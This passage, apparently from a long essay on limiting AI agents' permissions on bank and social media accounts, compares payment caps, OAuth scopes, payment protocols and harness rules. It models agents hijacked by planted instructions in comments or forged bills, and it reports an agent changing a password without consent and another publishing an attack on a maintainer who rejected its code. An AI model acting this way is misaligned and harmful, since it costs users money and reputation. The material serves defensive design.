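The cap reduces the expected loss by a factor of 120 without making the agent more reliable. To get the same reduction by improving the agent, its maker would have to cut the chance of failure from 1 in 100 to 1 in 12,000. The cap has to apply to the monthly total, because with a limit of 100 per payment, a hijacked agent could still take the 12,000 in 120 payments.

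This calculation treats a 1 percent chance of losing 12,000 as no worse than a certain loss of 120. Most households could absorb a loss of 120 much more easily than a loss of 12,000. At 1 percent a month, the chance of at least one failure in a year is about 11 percent.

Some losses are hard to measure in money. If the agent sends a user's private messages to a stranger, the user may lose no money, so a purely financial estimate of the harm could be zero. People also differ in how much they mind sharing financial data, so even the harm from a leaked balance has no standard monetary value.

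The calculation also assumes that the chance of failure doesn't depend on how much money the agent can reach, but attackers prefer rich targets. Suppose an attacker values the time and effort of each attempt at 5, and one attempt in 100 works. He gains an average of 120 per attempt against the agent that can reach 12,000, but only 1 against the capped agent, which isn't worth the effort. The cap may therefore make an attack less likely as well as less harmful. This deterrent is weak if attackers can't tell which agents have caps, and it may disappear if one planted comment can target thousands of agents with almost no effort.

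### Ten actions

The ratings below are rough judgements for an ordinary user with a few hundred followers. They cover both the agent's own mistakes and hijacks.

| Action | Possible harm | Can she undo it? | When would she notice? | Stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| View a balance (bank) | Loss of privacy if the agent passes it on | Not after a leak | Perhaps never | Low, unless the agent can also send messages |
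| Pay a known payee (bank) | The amount of the payment | Often, with the payee's help | On the next statement | Low for 84.20, rising with the amount |
| Add a payee (bank) | None until a payment follows | Yes, before the payment | Perhaps only after the payment | High if the agent can also pay |
| Change the contact address (bank) | Warnings and reset codes may go to a thief | Yes, while she can still log in | Late, because the warnings go elsewhere | High |
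| Read a feed (social) | Little by itself, but the agent may meet planted instructions | Nothing to undo | – | Low |
| Like a post (social) | Mild embarrassment | Yes, with one tap | Perhaps never | Low |
| Publish a post (social) | Harm to her reputation, and misled readers | Partly, since copies may remain | Within hours, if somebody replies | Medium, and high if many people trust the account |
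| Send a private message (social) | Leaked secrets, a damaged friendship, or a recipient who sends money | Rarely, once the recipient has read it | When the recipient answers | High |
| Delete an account (either) | Loss of records, posts and contacts | Sometimes, through customer service | At the next login | High |
| Change a password (either) | She loses access, and a thief may gain it | Yes, if account recovery still works | At the next login | High |

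Some of the most dangerous actions in the table do no immediate harm. Adding a payee causes no loss by itself, and changing a contact address may cause none for weeks, but both make a later theft easier. A system that rates each action only by its direct effect would allow them. Staff testers saw Muse change a user's password without consent, so even the last row is plausible.

Software has had trouble making these ratings. In *WebGuard*, Zheng, Liao and colleagues (2025) had people rate 4,939 actions on 193 websites. SAFE actions had trivial effects. LOW actions had minor, reversible effects on the user alone, such as adding an item to a shopping cart. HIGH actions had significant or irreversible consequences that might affect others or carry legal, financial or ethical risks, and they included deleting an account, sending an email and posting a public review. These definitions don't account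 for audience size, so they rate an ordinary user's posts as higher-stakes than the table above does.

The researchers then tested whether language models could predict the human ratings. Without special training, GPT-4o had the highest average accuracy, at 57.5 percent. On social and entertainment sites, OpenAI's o3 model recognized fewer than 40 percent of the HIGH actions. Training a small model on some of the ratings raised its average accuracy to 80.4 percent, but it still missed a third of the HIGH actions on social and entertainment sites, which the researchers had kept out of the training data. Newer models may well do better. The models repeatedly judged buttons by their labels, for example by rating "Checkout" as HIGH when clicking it didn't yet place an order.

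*OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, instead labels actions by whether they could create material risk beyond what the task requires. This would help catch an agent that deletes an account when the user asked it to change her profile picture. It is less useful as a measure of stakes, because an action the task requires can still do a lot of harm. If the user asks the agent to transfer her savings to a new account, she could lose all of them if the agent gets one digit of the account number wrong.

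### Two false posts

People usually argue that banking is high-stakes because money is hard to get back. Danny Lohrfink, cofounder of Wealth.com, says in The Daily Upside's *Why Some Banks Are Blocking AI Access* that "there's really no undo button on a wire transfer". A social media post can be deleted, but in two well-known cases a post caused harm before anyone could delete it. In both cases people hijacked the account and no AI agent was involved, so the cases show how much harm a post can do, but not how often an agent would publish a harmful one.

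At 1:07 p.m. on April 23, 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account, which had nearly 2 million followers, to falsely report two explosions at the White House and an injury to President Obama. Almost all US markets plunged within three minutes, and the companies in the S&P 500 briefly lost $136.5 billion in value (Reuters, *Hackers seize AP Twitter feed, send market moving bogus message*). The index fell 0.93 percent (Mikolajczak, *Wall St jumps after recovery from Twitter-led drop*). Twitter suspended the account after 15 minutes, by which time users had shared the post about 4,000 times (ABC News, *AP Twitter Hacked, Sends False Tweet of Explosions at White House*, 2013).

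Share prices took only seven minutes to return to their earlier levels, according to Quartz's *Someone could have just made a ton of money*, so the $136.5 billion was a short-lived fall in market value and the lasting losses were surely far smaller. Some losses remained after prices recovered, though. Risk Management Magazine's *Too Fast for the Market* (2013) explains that some investors have standing orders to sell automatically when a share falls to a certain price. In a crash this short, those orders sell near the bottom, and the investors can only buy back at a higher price. Quartz suggests that trading software reacting to the tweet made the fall so fast. This is plausible, but *Social Media, Financial Algorithms and the Hack Crash* cautions that the causes are hard to establish because the event was so fast and the companies keep their algorithms secret.

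In the second case, a false post appeared at 4:11 p.m. on January 9, 2024, on the X account of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. It announced that the SEC had approved exchange-traded funds that hold bitcoin. Staff published a correction from the chairman's account 15 minutes later, according to the SEC (2024). The price of a bitcoin rose by more than $1,000 after the false post and fell by more than $2,000 after the correction (Justice Department's *Alabama Man Sentenced to 14 Months*). The false post moved the market even though the SEC did approve the funds the next day (Insurance Journal, 2024).

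The SEC's X account held no money, but it was valuable to the hijackers because investors believed what it published. They acted "all to manipulate the value of Bitcoin", according to the Justice Department's *Alabama Man Sentenced in Hack of SEC X Account*. An expected-loss calculation based on the account's own contents would have missed this. The hijackers also used the account to like two posts, and staff simply removed the likes. The same account could be used for a trivial action and a market-moving one on the same afternoon.

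The hijackers persuaded a phone company to transfer the number linked to the account to a device they controlled, then used the number to reset the password. An agent that replaces a user's contact details with an attacker's could let the attacker reset the password in the same way, which is why the table rates the stakes of that action so high.

### An ordinary account

Most people's accounts have far less influence than this. If an agent posted the White House story from the account of a user with 200 followers, a few friends would ask whether somebody had hacked her. She could delete the post and apologize, and no market would move. If the same agent had her bank login, it could lose her 12,000. For users like her, the common claim is right about which site could directly cost them more money.

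The claim is less reliable for individual actions. If the agent pays the electricity company 84.20 twice, the company can refund the user or credit the extra payment to her next bill. If she writes her sister a complaint about her boss and the agent sends it to the boss, she may not be able to repair the damage. The harm from a private message like this doesn't depend on how many followers she has. An attacker who controls the agent could also message the user's mother, claiming that the user is stranded abroad and needs 3,000. If the mother sent the money, she would lose it even though the agent never opened a banking site.

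The stakes depend mainly on what the agent does, but the type of action isn't enough to rate them. The stakes of a payment depend on the amount and the payee, and those of a message depend on its contents and the recipient. The account also matters because it determines how much money the agent can reach or how many people will believe a post. The site alone is a poor guide to the stakes. A browser that blocks all banking sites would stop the agent from paying an electricity bill but would let it send any message to the user's mother.

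## Permissions for bank accounts

A bank can grant an agent one kind of action at a time, which is better than having a browser block the bank's whole site. The table below orders seven permissions by how much money a hijacked agent could directly cost the user, assuming she has 12,000 in her accounts and repeated payments are capped at 120 a month.

| Permission | What it allows | What a hijacked agent could do | Largest direct loss |
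|---|---|---|---|
| One balance | See how much is in the current account | Pass on the figure, if it has a way to send it | None |
| Transaction history | See who paid her and whom she paid | Pass on her income, debts and habits | None |
| Preparing a payment | Fill in a payment that she then releases | Fill in a thief's account number, which she may not notice | None unless she releases it |
| One fixed payment | Pay the electricity company 84.20, once | Pay too early and overdraw the account | 84.20, to a company she knows |
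| Repeated payments under a cap | Pay up to 120 a month | Use up the cap every month until somebody notices | 120 a month |
| Free transfers | Pay anyone any amount | Empty the accounts | 12,000 |
| Account settings | Change limits, contact details or the password | Lock her out, hide the bank's warnings and raise every other limit | 12,000, plus anything it borrows in her name |

Account settings come last because they control the other limits. A cap of 120 is worth nothing if the agent can raise it.

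Ranking the permissions by privacy would give a different order, because an agent that can only make one fixed payment learns almost nothing about the user, while one that reads her transaction history learns a great deal. The permissions also don't include one another. An agent can pay a bill without reading last year's transactions, although a bank may bundle the two permissions.

### A permission for one payment

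Ordinary OAuth scopes can't express "pay 84.20 to the electricity company". Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, give almost the same example, a transfer of 45 euros to one merchant, to show what scopes leave out. Their standard, also known as RFC 9396, adds a field called `authorization_details`, which holds a structured description of the access that a program wants. If the user's account is in euros, a request to pay her electricity bill might look like this, with an invented account number:

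```
[
  {
    "type": "payment_initiation",
    "actions": ["initiate", "status"],
    "locations": ["https://bank.example/payments"],
    "instructedAmount": {
      "currency": "EUR",
      "amount": "84.20"
    },
    "creditorName": "Electricity Company",
    "creditorAccount": {
      "iban": "DE00123456780000004711"
    },
    "remittanceInformationUnstructured": "October bill"
  }
]
```

The rest works as in ordinary OAuth, except that the user consents to these exact details and the bank checks each payment request against them. The standard's payment example also includes the action `cancel`, which the agent doesn't need in order to pay this bill.

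The value of `type` determines which other fields the request may contain. The bank must refuse a request with an unknown type, an unknown field or a missing required field. If the bank requires an amount and the agent's software omits it, the request fails instead of granting permission to pay any amount. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended this kind of fail-safe default.

The same format can separate the reading permissions. In one example, Lodderstedt and colleagues treat reading accounts, balances and transactions as three separate actions, so a bank could let an agent see a balance without the transaction history. Developers have to be careful when combining values, though, because an object that lists *m* actions and *n* kinds of data asks for all *m × n* combinations. An object that lists reading and writing for contacts and photos asks for four combinations, even if the program only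 needs to read contacts and write photos. To ask for just those two, the program has to send two objects.

A program can also ask for a token with only some of the permissions the user granted. An agent with permission to list accounts and make a payment could get a token that only allows listing accounts and pass it to a helper. The user's original grant stays the same, so the agent can still get a token with both permissions.

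The standard supplies the format, but each bank decides what its payment type means. The example above doesn't limit the number of payments or set an expiry date, so the bank's definition determines whether the token authorizes a payment of 84.20 once or every day. There is also no general method for telling which of two requests is broader, so a test like Progent's, which lets a permission shrink without asking the user, would need separate rules for each type.

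The agent also fills in the payee's name and account number. After reading a forged bill, it might enter the electricity company's name with the thief's account number, and the user would see a name she recognizes. A bank can catch this by checking whether the name matches the account. According to The Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026), a planned European regulation will extend such checks to more kinds of transfer. The check won't help if the thief has opened an account under a convincing company name and the bill uses that name too.

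### Tying approval to an amount and a payee

A hijacked agent could change a payment after the user approves it but before the bank receives it. European law addresses this risk with a requirement called dynamic linking. Article 5 in *Security measures for the application of strong customer authentication*, part of a 2018 EU regulation, requires that the payer be told the amount and payee, that the authentication code be specific to both, and that the code the bank accepts match the original amount and payee. According to the EBA, the EU's banking authority, the requirement comes from the second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), the current EU law on payments, and applies to remote electronic payments.

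Banks can implement this in several ways. In a simple version, the bank and the user's phone share a secret key *k*, and the phone calculates

code = MAC(*k*, amount, payee, *n*)

Here MAC is a message authentication code, a function whose output nobody can compute without the key, and *n* is a number that the bank uses only once. The phone shows "84.20 to Electricity Company", and the user approves it. If the agent then changes the amount to 842.00, the bank calculates a different code from the one it received and refuses the payment. Because *n* changes each time, the agent can't reuse the code later.

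This protects the payment only if the agent can't use the key or the approval button. An agent that controls the user's phone or reads the codes her bank texts her may be able to approve its own payments. The code also won't protect her if she believes the forged bill and approves the payment, because it will match the thief's account.

### Repeated payments under a cap

In the UK, variable recurring payments (VRPs) let a user approve a series of payments with a single consent, even if the amounts differ, as they usually do for monthly or quarterly electricity bills. She authenticates with the bank when she sets up the consent, and the bank then checks each payment against the consent's limits.

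Open Banking Limited maintains the UK's open-banking standards. Under its *Variable Recurring Payments API Profile*, a payment provider gets only a broad scope called `payments`, so a separate consent record at the bank holds the detailed limits. To use this API, the agent's maker would presumably have to become a regulated payment provider or work with one.

Open Banking Limited's *Domestic VRP consents* requires the record to include a maximum for each payment and at least one limit on the total paid over a period, from a day to a year. Start and end dates are optional. For an electricity bill, the user might allow up to £120 per payment and £120 per month, with permission ending after a year.

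The details of these limits matter more than one might expect. A monthly limit can follow the calendar or run from the day of the consent. If it follows the calendar, the bank reduces the first month's limit in proportion to the days left. A consent that the user gives on November 16 has 15 of the month's 30 days left, so the first limit is

120 × 15 / 30 = £60

and the bank would refuse her £84.20 bill. If the limit ran from the day of the consent, she would have the full £120 at once.

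A calendar limit also lets a hijacked agent spend £120 on November 30 and another £120 on December 1. If the cap is *C* per period and nobody notices the hijacking for *n* periods, the agent can spend up to *n × C*, or £1,440 over a year at £120 a month. The standard allows several limits at once, so the user could add a yearly limit of £1,000, which would still cover eleven bills of £84.20.

The data format makes the payee's account optional in the consent. If the consent leaves it out, a hijacked agent could send £120 a month to a stranger. Naming the electricity company's account prevents this, because every payment then has to go there, and the worst the agent can do is build up a large credit with the user's supplier.

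Some variable recurring payments (VRPs) need no further authentication after setup, as Open Banking Limited's *VRP Payments with SCA exemption* (2026) explains. (SCA, or strong customer authentication, requires at least two independent proofs of identity, such as a phone and a fingerprint.) Open Banking Limited's *VRP Payments with delegated SCA* (2026) describes an arrangement in which the user authenticates each payment with the provider. Each authentication is linked to the amount and the payee, and the consent can be more flexible. An agent that pays one known company a small sum could reasonably use the exemption. If the payee changes from month to month, authenticating each payment is worth the extra effort.

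Open Banking Limited's *Variable Recurring Payments* describes two uses of these payments. "Sweeping" payments move money between accounts that belong to the same person, and Danske Bank, for example, has an interface for them. With permission to make only these payments, an agent could move the user's spare cash into savings but couldn't pay a stranger. "Commercial" payments go to businesses. They are now live in the UK under a scheme run by a separate body, the UK Payments Initiative, and utility bills are one of the intended uses.

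In the commercial version, the business collects the money within limits the customer has set. The electricity company could collect its own payment, so the agent would need no payment permission. The agent could still read each bill and warn the user about unusual ones. This is probably the best application of least privilege for regular payments to companies that support the scheme, but it doesn't help with one-off payments, such as paying a plumber.

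### Payment systems built for agents

Several companies besides Stripe have built ways for an agent to pay by card. These methods differ in what they prove to the shop and to the bank that issued the card.

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. It relies on mandates, which are cryptographically signed records, so anyone who checks the signature can detect later changes. In the original design, if the user is present, she and the merchant both sign a "cart" that lists the items and the price. If she is away, she signs an "intent mandate" beforehand that describes what the agent may buy, within what limits and until when. A separate "payment mandate" shows the card network and the issuing bank that an agent took part and whether the user was present.

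For the electricity bill, the company would sign a demand for 84.20 and the user would sign her agreement to it. The agent couldn't then change the amount or the payee. An intent mandate such as "pay my electricity bill if it is under 100" is looser because the agent has to decide which bill to pay, so a forged bill for 95 from a merchant with a plausible name might satisfy it.

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, which followed in October 2025, mainly helps a shop tell approved agents from other bots. The agent signs its requests to the shop's website, and the shop checks the signature against a public key in a directory. The user signs nothing at this step. A separate Visa service gives the agent a token in place of the user's card number and applies the user's spending limits. Mastercard's Agent Pay also issues card tokens for particular agents. Mastercard has since added Verifiable Intent,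 a signed record of what the user authorized.

Stripe Link's single-use card numbers are simpler and need no new software at the shop. But unless the issuer sets an amount limit, the one permitted charge could still be large.

| System | What the user signs or approves | What the merchant can verify | What the card network or issuer can verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP2, user present | The merchant's exact cart | Her signature on that cart | That an agent took part and she was present |
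| AP2, user absent | Limits on a future purchase | Whether the cart fits those limits | That the agent bought without her there |
| Visa | Use of her card within limits | That the agent is an approved one | Whether the charge fits the limits on the token |
| Mastercard | Use of her card by a particular agent | That the agent is a registered one | Which agent holds the token and, with Verifiable Intent, what she authorized |
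| Stripe Link | Use of a card in her Link account | Only that the card number works | Whether this is the first charge, and whether it fits any limit on the number |

Announcements of support are a poor guide to how much people use these systems. Google named more than 60 organizations as backers of AP2 at its launch. Mastercard planned to enable Agent Pay for all its US cardholders by the end of 2025, but a cardholder who has it may never use it. In December 2025, Visa reported that it and its partners had completed hundreds of agent transactions, which is a trial-scale number for a card network. Those figures are about a year old, and use may have grown a lot since. Single-use numbers can become widely used most easily, because they work at shops that already take cards.

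Even without a signed cart, these systems have an advantage over letting the agent transfer money freely, because the agent never gets access to the savings, the transaction history or the account settings. The systems are of little use when the payee takes only bank transfers, and they don't help when the user asks the agent to move money between her own accounts.

### Whether to stop at read-only access

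US banks mostly prefer to let agents read accounts and leave payments to people. The strongest reason is that an agent with no payment function can't send money to a thief, however badly it behaves. Banks also have experience with read-only access. IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts* compares it to the permissions of budgeting apps such as Quicken and cites Axios's finding that many banks had approved it or were moving that way. Read-only access also lets banks put off the unsettled question of who pays for an agent's mistakes.

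Charles Schwab, which plans a read-only connection, has a further reason to be careful because an agent that can trade could do serious damage by selling a customer's shares at a bad moment, even if no money left the account. Outside tools couldn't place trades under the read-only approach that Business Today describes. Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, said the firm was blocking unauthorized agents to keep control of authentication and of the customer experience, according to IBTimes UK. Authentication is a security concern, but Schwab also has a commercial interest in controlling the customer experience, since a customer who manages her investments through Muse has less reason to open Schwab's app.

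An agent with read-only access to a bank account can't pay bills. It could find the electricity bill, check that the balance covers it and remind the user, but she would have to make the payment herself. This is a minor inconvenience for one bill a month, but it matters more to someone who is ill or travelling, or who finds online banking difficult.

She may also lose interest on her savings. Suppose she keeps 5,000 in a checking account at the average US rate of 0.1 percent, when another account pays 3.3 percent. An agent that moved the money would earn her

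5,000 × (0.033 − 0.001) = 160 a year

Banks fear losing this business. Danny Lohrfink of Wealth.com opposes letting agents make unsupervised transfers, but he says in The Daily Upside that most people would tell an agent to look for the best rate if it were that easy. He says the current friction keeps cash at the banks, which can lend it at higher rates. National Law Review notes that these cheap deposits fund lending, so borrowers might have to pay more if the deposits moved. Regulators can reasonably consider that effect, but it has nothing to do with whether an agent is safe.

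The 160 is still a weak argument for free transfers. If the agent could reach 12,000, the extra interest would cover the expected loss only if the chance of losing everything were below

160 / 12,000 ≈ 1.3 percent a year

Nobody has a reliable estimate of the true figure. A permission like Britain's "sweeping", which covers only transfers between a user's own accounts, would earn the same 160 without letting the agent pay strangers. A hijacked agent could still move the rent money into savings the day before the rent was due, and someone would have to verify that the user owns both accounts. But this risk is much smaller than that of letting the agent pay strangers, and having such an option undercuts the claim that banks must choose between read-only access and full control. The same is true of a permission to make one fixed payment to a saved payee.

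Read-only access also leaves the risk that the agent discloses what it reads. A thief who sees the user's transactions can learn her electricity supplier and roughly what she pays, and could then forge a more convincing bill. If the data include her full account and routing numbers, the thief may also be able to start a withdrawal without going through the agent.

Banks could narrow the reading permission too. To pay a bill, an agent needs to know only whether the account holds enough money, not the balance. The UK standard already has a "funds confirmation" request for this, which a provider can use only with the customer's consent. But if the agent may ask about any amount, it can work out the balance from yes-or-no answers by halving the possible range each time. Finding a balance between £0 and £12,000 to within one pound takes at most 14 questions, since 2¹⁴ is 16,384. To prevent this,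 the bank would have to limit the number of questions or accept them only for the amount of the bill.

### Rules on access to account data

In the United States, the CFPB's 2024 rule on sharing account data still has no effect. The rule implements section 1033 of the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act. According to the CFPB's *Personal financial data rights*, a federal court suspended the rule's compliance dates on October 29, 2025. The largest banks would otherwise have had to comply by April 1, 2026.

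The rule would have given customers a right to share data including 24 months of transactions, the terms of the account and personal account information, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Access to Consumer Financial Data*. When the CFPB issued the rule, it explained that an outside company could keep its access for up to a year before the customer had to authorize it again, and that withdrawing access had to be simple. This was an improvement on sharing a password, but it fell short of least privilege, because an agent needs far less data and time to pay one bill.

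Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB sends new Section 1033 open banking proposal to OIRA for review* (2026) reports that the CFPB's new proposal reached White House review in early August 2026, usually one of the last steps before publication for public comment. The contents weren't public yet. A few days later, PYMNTS's *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Could Put Data-Access Fees at Center* (2026) reported that the agency was moving to lift the ban on banks charging for data access, but this can't be confirmed until the text is published.

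National Law Review predicts that if the new rule confirms a dedicated interface with limited permissions and allows reasonable fees, banks will have both a legal basis and a financial incentive to let agents in through that interface. It advises banks to leave room in their customer terms for "an access method we expressly offer for that purpose". But a bank that wanted to keep its deposits could set the fee high enough to deter agents that might move them elsewhere.

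Europe has tried free access under PSD2, which gives customers the right to use licensed outside companies to read their payment accounts and start payments from them. A European bank therefore can't limit all outside companies to reading, as US banks can, although an agent's maker would need a licence or a licensed partner to use this right. The results have been mixed. In *The strategic impact of PSD3 and PSR* (Ifrim, 2026), Scott McInnes of the law firm Bird & Bird says that banks had to build the interfaces largely for potential competitors and couldn't charge them, which encouraged minimum compliance. He also describes unreliable interfaces, incomplete data and slow enforcement.

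The EU is close to replacing PSD2 with a new directive (PSD3) and a Payment Services Regulation (PSR). McInnes expects the regulation to improve the interfaces and their enforcement more than the banks' incentives. The regulation would also require a permission dashboard where customers can see which companies have access to their accounts and withdraw that access.

The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, adopted both texts on October 29, 2026, by 27 votes to 0. The European Parliament still had to vote as of November 19, according to The Legal 500, but the chair of its economic committee has said she will recommend accepting the texts unchanged (Berryman, 2026, *Two EU sites, two clocks*). If the Parliament adopts them, the texts must be signed and published, and they enter into force 20 days after publication. Member states would then have 21 months to put the directive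 into national law, according to Arthur Cox's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published*. Even if the texts were published in January 2027, that deadline would fall in late 2028.

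## Permissions for social media accounts

US banks are only starting to decide how to give agents access, but social media platforms have let users connect outside programs for well over a decade. Most platforms offer separate permissions for different kinds of action, but none of the platforms compared below offers one limited to answering comments on a single post, which the user's second errand requires.

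### What a user can grant separately

Reddit is a discussion site, Mastodon is a network of independently run servers, and Bluesky uses an open standard called the AT Protocol. The Facebook row covers Pages, the public profiles of businesses and public figures, because Facebook stopped letting outside programs post to personal profiles in 2018.

| Platform | Reading | Posting | Private messages | Following | Settings |
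|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | Separate | One scope for posting, deleting and reposting | Separate scopes for reading and sending | Separate, but only for large customers | No general scope |
| Instagram | Separate | Separate from answering comments | Separate | Not offered | Not offered |
| Facebook Pages | Separate | Separate from answering comments | Separate | Not offered | Separate |
| Reddit | Separate | One scope for posts and comments, another for editing and deleting | One scope for reading and sending | Separate | Separate |
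| Mastodon | Separate | One scope for posting and deleting | No separate scope | Separate | Separate for the profile |
| Bluesky | Public posts need no permission | Creating, changing and deleting are separate | Separate | Separate | Separate for email and handle |

Permissions for private messages vary the most between platforms. PRAW's *Working with Refresh Tokens*, part of the manual for a popular Reddit programming library, describes a single scope for both reading the inbox and sending messages. Mastodon's *OAuth Scopes* lists no separate scope for private messages. A private message on Mastodon is an ordinary post with a restricted audience, so a user can't let a program publish posts without also letting it send private messages, or vice versa.

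Old, broad permissions also remain available alongside the new ones. On Bluesky, a scope called `transition:generic` gives a program the same access as an App Password, a substitute password for outside apps. According to AT Protocol's *Permission Requests*, such scopes let a program create, change or delete any of the user's records, including posts made with other apps. The document advises developers against using them, but AT Protocol's *Implementing OAuth Scopes* reports no plans to withdraw them. A developer called underreacted wrote a guide to replacing `transition:generic` after finding the official documentation on narrower permissions too hard to follow.

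Developers may also request every permission their product could use. Tuitbot's *scopes.rs*, from the code of an automation tool for X, requires twelve scopes at once, including those for reading and sending private messages. SocialHub, a tool for answering comments and messages, asks for permission to manage the customer's advertisements. It promises never to post against the customer's will, but the permission doesn't enforce that promise. Meta's own rules cause some of this excess. If a user got her role on the connected Page through Meta's Business Manager, Meta's *Comment Moderation* also requires two advertising permissions for a program that answers Instagram comments through Facebook's login.

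### The smallest grant for answering comments

An agent that answers comments has to read them and publish replies. These are the narrowest permissions that allow both:

| Platform | Smallest grant | What else it allows |
|---|---|---|
| X | `tweet.read`, `tweet.write`, `users.read` | New posts, reposts, replies to anyone, deleting any of her posts |
| Instagram | `instagram_business_basic`, `instagram_business_manage_comments` | Replies under all her posts, deleting or hiding comments, switching comments off |
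| Facebook Pages | `pages_read_user_content`, `pages_manage_engagement` and basic access to the Page | Comments under all the Page's posts, deleting other people's comments |
| Reddit | `read`, `submit` | New posts, comments anywhere on the site |
| Mastodon | `read:statuses`, `write:statuses` | New posts, private messages, deleting her posts |
| Bluesky | `atproto`, `repo:app.bsky.feed.post?action=create` | New posts, replies to anyone |

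On X, permission to reply gives an agent more access than it needs for replying, because the platform treats a reply as a normal post with an extra field containing the ID of the post it answers (*Create or Edit Post*). The agent can leave out that field and publish a new post to all the user's followers. X's *v2 authentication mapping* lists deletion under the same scope, so the agent can also delete the user's posts.

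Instagram avoids this by treating comments and posts as different kinds of objects. An agent with only the comment permission can't publish photos or send messages that require the messaging permission. But it can delete criticism or switch off comments, perhaps because it followed instructions in a stranger's comment. These permissions also cover only professional accounts, which Instagram offers to businesses and creators, so a user with an ordinary account would have to convert it or give the agent access another way.

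Bluesky has separate permissions for creating and deleting posts, and Reddit has a separate scope for editing and deleting. On either platform, an agent with permission only to post can't delete its own bad reply, so the user has to do it. This restriction seems worth the inconvenience, because permission to delete would also let a hijacked agent erase years of posts. An ideal permission would combine Instagram's separation of comments from posts with Bluesky's separation of creating from deleting, and would apply to only one thread.

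For a one-off task, the developer can also leave out X's `offline.access` scope. According to Bump.sh's copy of X's specification, the agent can't request a refresh token without this scope, so its access ends when the first token expires.

### Limits that the agent's own software can add

The agent's maker can enforce a narrower limit in the harness. Suppose the user's latest post has the number 311. A rule for the reply tool might be:

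```
allow reply(comment, text) only if
    thread_of(comment) == 311
    and not already_answered(comment)
    and replies_today < 20
    and not contains_link(text)
```

The first condition is slightly harder to check than it looks. On X, the reply field holds the ID of the comment being answered, not the original post, so the software has to look up which thread the comment belongs to. On Instagram, the notification for a new comment includes the post's ID. In both cases, the software should get this information from the platform rather than the model, because a model that has read a planted comment might supply a false thread ID.

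Blocking links removes the easiest way for a hijacked agent to send the user's friends to a fraudulent website, but the agent can still spell out the address in words or tell readers to search for a certain company. To prevent private messages, the developer can avoid requesting the permission or providing the tool to send them. On Mastodon, the software must also check every post's audience, because the permission to post covers private messages.

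A daily cap on posts is easy to add, and it mainly prevents the agent from spamming everyone the user knows. OpenTweet (2026), a paid service that publishes posts for agents, has plans with 10 or 20 posts a day. A cap protects a reputation less well than it protects a bank balance, because the first of 20 replies could end a friendship and the other 19 may add little further harm.

Limiting the agent to drafts guards against risks that the other limits miss. The harness gives the agent a tool for saving replies but none for publishing them, and the user publishes the ones she likes. A planted instruction can then produce only a bad draft. Platforms offer little support for drafts. According to X's changelog (*変更履歴*), X added functions for drafting and publishing Articles, its long-form format, in June 2026, but a request to create an ordinary post has no draft option. The drafts therefore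 have to stay in the agent's own app. The user can review a dozen drafts together, and on Instagram the app can then send the approved replies in a single batch.

### The case for looser permissions

Suppose the user gets 20 comments a day. If she has to approve every reply, she makes about 600 decisions a month, compared with one for the electricity bill. At ten seconds each, they take 100 minutes. Many of the replies will be variations on "thank you", which she could have typed herself in the same time. Most mistakes also do little harm. If the agent thanks someone for a sarcastic compliment, the user can delete the reply.

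The main objection is that deleting a post doesn't delete the copies. People take screenshots, and some get the text in a notification. Software copies posts even faster. Since June 2026, X has let outside programs subscribe to a user's account and receive a notification in real time when she publishes or deletes a post. X's *Developer Guidelines* give developers 24 hours to delete their copy of a post removed from X, so a copy may outlast the original by a day, or longer if a developer ignores the rule. Mastodon servers pass posts to one another, and the user's server can only ask the others to delete their copies. X also lets paying subscribers edit posts through its programming interface, but only within an hour of posting.

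A clumsy thank-you does no harm because nobody wants to copy it, but people do copy insults and leaked secrets. It still seems reasonable for an ordinary user to let an agent reply without approval if its software limits it to one thread and blocks links. The software can't recognize every insult, so the user accepts a small chance of a really bad one. This argument doesn't apply to private messages or new posts, which are rarer and can do more harm, or to accounts like the Associated Press's, where one false post moved the stock market.

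A case from February 2026 shows what can happen when an agent publishes without review, although it involved a blog rather than a social network. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the charting software Matplotlib, rejected a code contribution from an OpenClaw agent that used the name MJ Rathbun. The agent then published a post attacking him by name and accusing him of prejudice against AI. Its operator later wrote to Shambaugh anonymously, claiming not to have ordered the post or read it before publication. The claim is hard to verify, and the operator had an obvious reason to make it. If it is true, the agent responded badly to a refusal without being hijacked, and it was able to publish the attack because its permissions didn't require a person to approve a draft first.

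### What the platforms forbid

A platform's rules may forbid an agent's action even if the user has given the agent the right permission. Under X's *Automation rules* (2026), for example, authorizing a program through OAuth doesn't by itself count as consent to automated actions. The developer must also describe those actions to the user, get her express consent, and stop them as soon as she asks. Anyone who wants to run an AI bot that replies to people needs X's written approval first. Automated replies may go only to people who have shown that they want contact, for instance by replying to the user's post, and only once per interaction.

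X also enforces a reply limit in software. Since February 23, 2026, it has refused replies to a post through its programming interface unless the post's author has mentioned the replying account or quoted one of its posts (Roboin's *X cracks down on engagement-farming AI slop with API reply limits* (2026)). The limit applies to the access that developers can buy online, not to Enterprise contracts, so a large agent maker could avoid it. A comment under the user's post normally includes her handle automatically, so it may count as a mention, but the published conditions leave this unclear.

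An agent could get around the limit by controlling a browser, but X forbids programs from operating its website and threatens permanent suspension if they do. Users are responsible for what programs do through their accounts, so someone who lets a browser agent answer even ten friendly comments risks losing the account.

X's automation rules mostly protect people from spam, not users from their own agents, so the strictest rules don't always cover the actions that are riskiest for the user. A like is about the most harmless thing an agent can do in a user's name, yet X bans automated likes, and in April 2026 it removed likes, follows and quote posts from the access it sells online. A new post can embarrass the user in front of every follower, but an agent may publish one without special approval as long as it follows the other rules. X has reason to worry about spam, since Search Engine Journal's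 *X Live-Tweets Its Fight Against Chatbot Spam In Real-Time* reports that some spammers were using Grok, an AI model, to post large numbers of replies automatically.

X also requires automated accounts to carry a label and name their operator. According to X's *About automated account labels*, the label indicates that an account is not run by a human. It suits a weather bot better than the account of a person who writes her own posts and lets an agent answer some of the comments. Her account would mislead readers with or without the label, because both she and the agent write for it.

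Meta relies more on review to control access. According to Meta's *Instagram Platform*, a developer whose program serves other people's professional Instagram accounts needs Advanced Access, which Meta grants after reviewing the program. This review can catch a program that requests too much access, but it happens before the agent reads any comments, so it can't catch what the agent later does in response to them.

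### Other people's data

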